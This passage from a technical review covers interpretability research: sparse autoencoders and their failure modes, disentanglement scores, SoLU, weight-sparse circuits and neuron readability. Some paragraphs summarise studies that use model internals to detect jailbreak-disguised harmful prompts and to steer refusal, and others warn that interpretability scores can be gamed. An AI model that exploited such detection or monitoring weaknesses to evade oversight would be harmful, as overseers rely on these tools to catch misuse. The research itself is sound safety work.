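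Zhang and Sugiyama propose deriving scores from logical definitions, so that a perfect score guarantees the property. Some of their scores can serve directly as training objectives. But they note that a network that gives every picture the same code scores perfectly on keeping factors separate, since no coordinate responds to the wrong factor. Training therefore also needs a score that penalizes lost information. Both scores require the true factors, and the guarantee covers only perfect scores. Trained models are nearly always imperfect, and two such scores can still rank imperfect models differently.

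Colin and colleagues propose training models to have features that are active in small, concentrated areas, a target that needs no list of factors. In their results, people better understood the models with more concentrated features, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2 on all three measures of understanding. But a feature could be active in one small patch of every picture and still mean nothing to a person. Nobody had optimized the models in the study for this measure of concentration, so only a new human study of models trained on it could show whether the correlation would hold.

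## Did sparse autoencoders run into the same problems in language models?

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features from vision models, and other researchers use them to look for readable features in language models. An SAE is much like the autoencoders used in disentanglement research, but it learns from a model's activations instead of pictures. It may therefore share their weaknesses, and several groups have tested whether it does.

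### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a text, each layer computes an activation $x$, a list of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word). An SAE's encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$ with one number per feature, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,z + b_D$$

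ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or active by some positive amount. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies every direction by its feature's activity and adds up the results. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \lambda\underbrace{\|z\|_1}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

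The sparsity penalty adds up all the activities in $z$, so training turns off every feature that would add more to the penalty than it takes off the reconstruction error. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.

In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, $x$ has 2,304 numbers. An SAE for it might have 73,728 features, with about 160 active on a typical token. Newer designs mostly enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activities and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

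Like the loss of a β-VAE, the loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) combines a reconstruction error with a penalty on using the code, and neither loss includes a term for concepts. In both cases, researchers hope that the code with the lowest loss will also be readable. But a VAE compresses thousands of pixels into about ten coordinates and has a nonlinear decoder, while an SAE has many more features than input dimensions and a linear decoder.

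### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

The theorem does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because their training objective no longer treats the entangled alternatives as equally good. Suppose two features have directions at right angles and are never active together. A token with the first feature has the code (1, 0), so the activities add up to 1. If the SAE used directions rotated by 45 degrees, the same token would need the code (0.71, 0.71), which adds up to 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the true directions. Linear ICA avoids the problem in the same way, since its sources become identifiable if they are not Gaussian.

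Sparsity makes the dictionary identifiable only if each of the model's activations is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, and only under further conditions. If up to $k$ features can be active at once, every set of $2k$ directions must be linearly independent. Otherwise, two different codes with up to $k$ active features each could produce the same activation. The data must also contain enough different combinations of features. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together without additional assumptions.

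This last condition probably fails often in language, because many concepts imply others. Every pig is a mammal, so a token about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. If their directions are at right angles and each has an activity of 1, the sparsity penalty for the token is 2. But an SAE could learn one feature that points along the sum of the two directions. The pig token then needs only that feature, which reduces the penalty to 1.41, and the "mammal" feature can stay off. The reconstruction is still perfect, so the SAE loss is lower when the "mammal" feature doesn't respond to pigs.

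Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5% because other features have absorbed those cases. Träuble and colleagues found a similar problem in VAEs. When factors were correlated, the entangled model fit better than the disentangled one, so more optimization would make the problem worse.

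In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs under much easier conditions. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with independent features, 20 of them active on average. They also gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about two-thirds of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200.

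TopK's success is evidence that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three designs failed for another reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features allows fewer alternative solutions. When they made some features much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them common. This is a bad sign for safety audits, because the features an auditor most wants to find may be rare.

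### What learning to predict text determines

SAEs can only recover stable features if training gives the language model itself stable internals. In its last layer, a language model compares a representation of the text so far, $f(x)$, with a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Multiplying every $f(x)$ by an invertible matrix $A$, and every $g(y)$ by the transpose of $A^{-1}$, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So even perfect prediction can determine $f$ at best up to an invertible linear map.

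Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the texts and tokens are varied enough, two models with identical predictions have last-layer representations that differ only by a linear map. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2024, without requiring this variety, that certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them.

This is a stronger guarantee than an unsupervised VAE has. A direction that encodes some concept in one model has a counterpart in the other. But the linear map between the models can be a rotation, so the guarantee does not extend to individual neurons. It also applies only to models with exactly the same predictions, and only to their last layer, whereas researchers usually train SAEs on middle layers.

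### Different seeds, different features

VAEs trained with different random seeds learned different coordinates, which was a sign of underdetermination. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, looked for the same sign in SAEs. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the starting weights.

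Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them to maximize their total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

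Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlapped less between runs than smaller ones. Even with nine SAEs to compare, about 35% of features appeared in only one. The size result counts against a harmless explanation for the differences, that a language model has far more features than any SAE can hold and each run finds a different sample of them. If SAEs were sampling from a fixed list, larger ones should cover more of it and overlap more. Many unshared features did have good descriptions, which fits the sampling explanation. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the second SAE had nothing like it.

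Longer training increased the overlap, as did using the $\|z\|_1$ penalty instead of TopK. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local optima where training can settle. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

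### Scores that random networks can match

Because nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, researchers have language models describe and score them. One model is given passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the score measures how accurate these predictions are.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* whether a high automated interpretability score shows that a model has learned anything. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies with weights replaced by random numbers, and on the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed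 a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

Each SAE was scored on a random sample of 100 features. The control scored near chance, but SAEs on randomized models often scored about as well as those on trained models, especially for the larger models. Even a clearly bad SAE, which had very few features and reconstructed activations much worse than usual, got similar description scores.

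Even a random network gives the same word the same input every time, so its output isn't noise. In one untrained model, a feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes or people who train others. Such a feature is easy to predict, but it reflects the text more than any computation. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in randomized ones. So the SAEs did find a difference in trained models that the average description score did not capture. This closely parallels the untrained image network that outscored a trained one on some disentanglement scores.

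Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but prevented or limited learning in parts of the SAE. One version kept the decoder's directions random throughout training. A milder version let each direction change but required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Across several designs, the milder version scored close to fully trained SAEs on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from one feature (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

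These results are less damaging than they first appear. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves room for a large learned component, with 60% of the direction's length. With fully random directions, an SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and its score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. It could still match a fully trained SAE at predicting a concept from one feature, at 0.70, because a few of its tens of thousands of random features will happen to track almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a critique of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

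### Assumptions built into each design

Locatello and colleagues concluded that unsupervised disentanglement needs inductive biases that match the data. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explicitly extends this conclusion to SAEs by working out which concepts each type of encoder can detect. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK features can isolate concepts that lie at different angles, but TopK allows every concept the same number of active features.

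Neither assumption is safe. Language models appear to represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, and other concepts as a single direction. In a two-dimensional test with artificial clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had features that identified the easily separated cluster with a perfect F1 score of 1, which requires a feature to be active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. For a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest, their F1 scores never exceeded 0.5.

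Hindupur and colleagues then made five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a $k$ that suited the simplest concept was far too small for the most complex one. They designed a new SAE, SpaDE, that avoids both assumptions, and it did better in these tests. The results are good evidence for their analysis but weaker evidence for SpaDE, because they designed the tests around the properties it was built to handle. SpaDE does assume that concepts lie some distance apart, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim it is the best choice in general.

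In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) used artificial languages because knowing the grammar told them what a model has to keep track of. Disentanglement research used artificial pictures for the same reason. They trained small transformers on sequences of matched brackets (Dyck-2), arithmetic expressions (Expr) and a fragment of English, then trained SAEs on the activations. To test an SAE, they replaced the activations with its reconstructions and measured how often the model still produced valid strings. The original models did so more than 99% of the time. The table gives the averages for TopK SAEs, grouped by which quantities they rescaled to a standard size.

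| Language | Nothing rescaled | Inputs and decoder | Inputs only | Inputs and reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 49.3% | 3.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Expr | 99.9% | 69.1% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| English | 92.5% | 50.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% |

A technical choice that most readers would never notice could make the difference between near-perfect reconstructions and useless ones. SAEs with the $\|z\|_1$ penalty did worse still. Their best average was 33.3%, and they consistently failed to produce interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose found this kind of SAE more consistent between seeds, so such consistency may be a poor guide to quality.

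Even when a feature accurately tracked a property of the text, changing it did not always change the model's output. In the arithmetic language, one feature was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. Menon and colleagues set this feature to its maximum, to zero and to the negative of its maximum, expecting the model to stop too early or too late. In the examples they report, the model still generated exactly the number of expressions that the sequence needed. Changing a feature for adjectives also had essentially no effect. The model may have used other copies of the same information.

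Their proposed remedy draws on the disentanglement methods that learn from pairs of pictures. It treats tokens from the same sequence as related examples and adds a loss term that rewards features with causal effects. In early tests on these artificial languages, it often produced features that were both interpretable and causally effective.

### Correlated concepts and steering

Researchers often want to steer a model, or change its behaviour, by turning a feature up or down. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look disentangled can also be steered separately. They generated 382,884 sentences labelled by voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how strongly two of these concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. They trained SAEs and supervised probes on activations from Pythia-70M and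 Gemma-2-2B.

Probes identified the concepts much better than SAEs did. Most methods, including probes, became less accurate once the correlation between two concepts exceeded 0.5, although in theory a few sentences that break the correlation are enough to separate them. On a version of the DCI scores, the SAEs had high disentanglement and low completeness, meaning that most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. It took at least ten features per concept before adding more made little difference. The copied representation of position and size had the same pattern.

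These scores suggest that turning up one feature should change one concept. To check, Mueller and colleagues turned up the most influential feature for each concept and measured the effect on all of them. Their selectivity measure divides the effect on the intended concept by the summed effects on the others:

$$S = \frac{|\text{change in the intended concept}|}{\sum |\text{changes in the other concepts}|}$$

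Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in all but one of the twelve reported settings, so the side effects together were usually at least three times as large as the intended effect. That total covers several concepts, each with two or more values, so a typical single side effect was smaller than the intended one. A few features were much more selective than average. Selectivity was about as low when the concepts were almost uncorrelated, so correlations in the training data do not explain the low selectivity.

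The side effects were at least predictable. When Mueller and colleagues turned up two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. But a high disentanglement score did not predict whether changing a feature would leave other concepts alone. This failure is more surprising because the tests covered only four concepts in simple generated sentences, and real text has many more concepts to disturb. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports similar side effects in practice. Turning up features linked to refusal made a model harder to trick into harmful answers but also lowered its performance on several unrelated benchmarks.

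### Do better scores mean more useful features?

For years, most new SAE designs aimed for lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token by giving each activation its own feature, but those features would explain nothing. They trained more than 200 SAEs with seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including how well single features match known concepts, how well a model can describe the features, and whether removing a few features deletes one concept while leaving others intact.

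SAEs that did better on the traditional measures did not reliably do better on the practical ones. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew as the SAEs got larger. Anyone choosing designs by reconstruction error would have rejected them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

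A larger set of scores helps only if the scores are reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the measures in SAEBench. The measures' rankings of four very different SAEs roughly agreed (average rank correlation 0.44), but their rankings of four variants of the same design were almost unrelated (0.08). Carbonneau and colleagues had found similarly weak agreement among disentanglement scores.

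Two of the measures test whether removing features deletes the right concept. Their scores could fall as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, one of them was negatively correlated with true quality at some settings. For several measures, the best of the four variants was different for each of three training seeds. The most reliable measure tests how well a few features predict labelled concepts, using 113 data sets instead of the usual five, but it also did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

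Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, skipped such proxies and tried to use SAEs for a real task: detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. They expected SAE features to have an advantage because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

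The result was the opposite. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the raw activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

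*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a much broader comparison. SAE features sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods did not consistently improve performance. This finding, together with other negative results, led the DeepMind team to lower the priority of basic SAE research.

These tests are hard to interpret because they start with a concept people chose. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it. Smith and colleagues consider this possible, but also think their SAEs missed or distorted some relevant concepts. Which explanation is right makes little difference to someone who needs a detector.

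### Where sparse autoencoders help

A supervised method has an advantage if people already know what they are looking for. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) compared SAEs with dictionaries built from labels, on a task where a small model must complete a sentence with the right name. The SAEs found interpretable features for the task, but the supervised features were better for controlling the model.

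The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to label. Peng and colleagues made this distinction in the title of a 2025 paper, "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts". For example, while preparing their experiment, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have learned to look for punctuation. They removed this flaw from the data before training any detectors, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs. However, "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws.

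*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an SAE to find the kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. It trains the SAE on representations of words in context, together with the probabilities that the models gave those words. For this purpose, a feature only has to point to a pattern that someone can check. If another seed would have found different patterns, the first set is incomplete but still useful. An auditor who wants to conclude that a model has no dangerous features needs a complete list.

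Acting on features has also worked well in a few cases. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites one study that used SAEs to remove bias from classifiers, and another in which deleting SAE features was better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) when labels were scarce. It notes that each study examined a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour.

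Some known problems have also become smaller. For example, Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduced feature absorption. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues and Chanin improved the tests. Researchers can now compare a new design with SAEs that have random components and check it on artificial data with 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies, such as "pig" under "mammal".

### Reading a finished model and changing one

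Training an SAE doesn't change the language model, so many of the SAE's failures are not evidence that the model itself is unreadable. In DeepMind's test, a linear probe could detect harmful intent almost perfectly from the same activations. The seed experiments compared two SAEs trained on the same model, so the disagreement came from the SAEs.

Training the model itself to be interpretable could avoid some of these problems. An SAE has to work with however the model organizes its concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues show that it can fail badly when its design assumes the wrong organization. A model trained with sparse internals could learn to organize its concepts the way the design assumes. It would also have no reconstruction error, because its readable units would do the computation. If two training runs produced different features, both sets could be correct, since they would belong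 to two different models.

However, the incentive for absorption is the same whether or not the model is finished. A model penalized for every active unit can reduce the penalty by using one unit for "pig and mammal" and leaving the "mammal" unit off. Someone relying on the "mammal" label would then make wrong predictions about pigs, as with an SAE. Description scores could also become less trustworthy. Random networks already earn high scores by responding to single words, and training that rewards a language model for such scores can change the model to make it easier to describe, which an SAE cannot do.

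## What happened when language models were built to have readable neurons and circuits?

In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic changed one formula inside a language model to make its neurons easier to read. They reasoned in *Softmax Linear Units* that it should be easier to stop concepts from overlapping during training than to separate them afterwards.

The change affects the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers of a transformer, which process each token separately, while attention layers move information between tokens. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It then adds the output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read. The neurons are the numbers between the two matrices.

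### Making neurons compete

The usual nonlinear function treats each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete, the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. If one neuron in a group of four has the value 4 and the rest are 0, SoLU leaves the 4 almost unchanged, at 3.8. If a feature is spread evenly over the four as (1, 1, 1, 1), SoLU cuts each value to a quarter. So when a feature needs to have a strong effect, SoLU favors giving it a neuron of its own.

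By itself, SoLU made models predict text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by following SoLU with another LayerNorm, an operation that shifts and rescales a list of numbers to a standard mean and spread. The models they trained this way had 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size.

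Three of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly and had a minute or two to find a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found a plausible rule for about 60% of the SoLU neurons, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones.

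In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. The difference is about five neurons out of 60 and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize, but they don't know. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU itself may account for only about half of the improvement.

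### Features in the faint activations

The extra LayerNorm restored performance partly by undoing what SoLU had done. LayerNorm ignores the overall size of its input, so the sum at the bottom of the softmax formula, which does the suppressing, cancels out:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

Suppose two features use the same pair of neurons, one strongly, with inputs (4, 4, 0, 0), and one weakly, with inputs (1, 1, 0, 0). After SoLU, the two neurons each have an activation of about 2.0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. LayerNorm then turns both cases into (1, 1, −1, −1), so the rest of the model receives the same signal. But the raters were looking at the activations before LayerNorm, where the second feature is faint. VAEs had a similar mismatch, because training penalized the samples while people read the means.

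Elhage and colleagues looked for signs that their models used this route. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described body parts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples of its activity by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were far more common after LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal, unblinded check of one neuron. But the team had the same strong impression from other neurons, and performance had recovered only once the model could use weak activations again.

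The rating test could not detect this because it used only strong activations. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the test. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall, but later experiments made them doubt this, at least when someone optimizes for readable strong activations. One of the three raters was less willing to ignore weak activations and put the ordinary models at about 20% instead of 40%, so the result depends heavily on which activations a rater considers.

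SoLU did make some neurons easier to understand. In a one-layer model, a neuron's effect on the output is simple enough to calculate from the weights, so researchers can check their interpretation of the neuron. For example, one neuron was active on base64, a code that writes data as random-looking letters and digits. Its weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words, as expected of a base64 neuron. In larger models, the team could for the first time make sense of many neurons in the earliest MLP layer.

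SoLU made some neurons easier to interpret, but the rating overstated how much of the model had become interpretable. Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU an improvement, but they warn that someone who looked only at its activations could get "a false sense that one understands all the features". That risk may outweigh the gain for anyone who needs a complete account of the model.

### Setting most weights to zero

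Even a neuron with a single meaning usually connects to thousands of others, which makes it hard to trace how the model uses it. In "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead of the activations. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so limiting connections favors models that keep each concept in one place.

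They measured readability by the size of circuits, the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still perform the task to a fixed standard while every other unit was held at its average activation. Circuit size was the number of non-zero connections among the units in that set.

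Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on training text. The circuit that matches a string's closing quotation mark to its opening one is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention layer then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

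This is better evidence than the SoLU ratings because it includes a causal test. If a circuit can do the task with everything else set to its average, the important part of the computation isn't in faint activations elsewhere. But some of the 16-fold advantage comes from the counting method. In an ordinary network, nearly every pair of units in neighbouring layers has a non-zero weight between them, so counting non-zero weights favours a model trained to have few. The test of DIP-VAE-I had the same weakness. The descriptions of individual circuits are therefore more convincing than the ratio.

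The 20 circuits also cover only the chosen tasks. The units outside them still help the model predict everything else in its training text, and small circuits for quotation marks are little evidence of how readable those units are. Legibility rose for the chosen behaviours, but whether it rose in the rest of the network is an open question.

Weight-sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar capability. At a given size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than current language models have. In 2026, researchers proposed sparsely gated linear neurons to try to avoid the extra compute.

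### Why networks have preferred axes

Ordinary language models apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which should help someone who wants to read the neurons because it prevents their coordinates from rotating freely. A VAE's coordinates can rotate without changing how well the model fits, because its prior is a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. Parts of a transformer, including its last layer, have the same freedom. Elhage and colleagues explain that this freedom exists wherever a vector is written and read only through matrix multiplications and additions, as in the residual stream.

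MLP neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves two neurons with values (0, 1) unchanged. If we first rotate these values by 45 degrees, they become (−0.71, 0.71), and ReLU turns them into (0, 0.71). Rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1), so a later layer can't simply undo the rotation. The neurons are therefore the network's preferred set of axes, or "privileged basis".

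This is the kind of inductive bias that the impossibility theorem requires. In VAEs, independent noise in each coordinate had a similar effect. In both cases, though, the bias favors axes that suit the computation, which may not match concepts that people have names for. Elhage and colleagues say only that a nonlinearity makes it plausible for features to line up with neurons. A model may still represent features with overlap if it gains enough by storing extra ones.

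Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the choice of axes makes a large practical difference. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and sentences that call for a singular or plural verb. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set the others to their average activation. If $m$ is the strength of the preference for the correct verb, the circuit's score is

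$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{all units averaged})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{all units averaged})}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone produces as strong a preference as the whole model. The reverse test was to remove only the circuit, which should make the preference vanish.

Earlier studies had compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the output of the MLP layer, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons before this mixing, and found circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. A layer has more neurons than output coordinates, so the change of axes may not account for the whole difference, but a difference that large is hard to explain by the number of units alone. When they also used a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect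 scores on held-out sentences. Circuits of neurons were then as small as circuits of SAE features, and had no reconstruction error.

A small circuit may still consist of neurons that nobody can describe, so Arora and colleagues traced a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. The neurons' labels predicted the effects of this steering, which is close to what legibility requires.

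### The case that ordinary networks are already readable

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped produce. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had considered that cats and cars might share something deep, but thought it simpler to assume that the network had grouped unrelated things.

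An explanation like this is easy to find after the fact, since almost any two pictures share some shape. It becomes convincing if it predicts new cases, such as a response to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars.

Cammarata's retraining experiments are harder to dismiss. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and to architectural problems that overloaded the later layers. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would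 predict unrelated concepts sharing a neuron.

If these ratings are right, they are encouraging evidence for using architecture as an inductive bias. Nobody designed the improvements to raise a readability score, so training did not reward hiding unreadable features. But InceptionV1 is a small image model, and Cammarata presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata gives a rough estimate for language models, based on preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, that treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

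The models, the tools and the standard for what counts as one job all changed between those two figures. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. On this view the neuron has one job that has branched out. A stricter rater could count two or three, and someone who knew only the first meaning would fail to predict the last. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how weak an activation one considers. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against optimizing any single "cleanliness" score, which is sensible because the definition is so loose.

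### Testing the descriptions

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supplied more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the Goodfire team set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero each time the model ran, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

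This addresses the problem that SoLU raised, because removing the faint activations should do serious damage if they carry most of the hidden features. Tigges and colleagues call the 2.9% rise in loss modest, but a small percentage can matter a good deal. In Elhage and colleagues' models, which had losses of 1.6 to 3 nats, a change of 0.01 nats was worth about 5% of a model's size. At that rate, a 2.9% rise would be like making the model a fifth to a third smaller. The conversion is rough because the two sets of models are very different, but it suggests that the weak activations contain something useful. We can't tell from an average over ordinary text whether they matter more in rare situations.

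To find out what each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though some were still polysemantic. Modes define a neuron's function better than similarity between texts does, because they depend on how the model uses the neuron.

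AI research agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the team tested in three ways:

| Test of a description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace strong activations with values predicted from the description | Recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be recovered |
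| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

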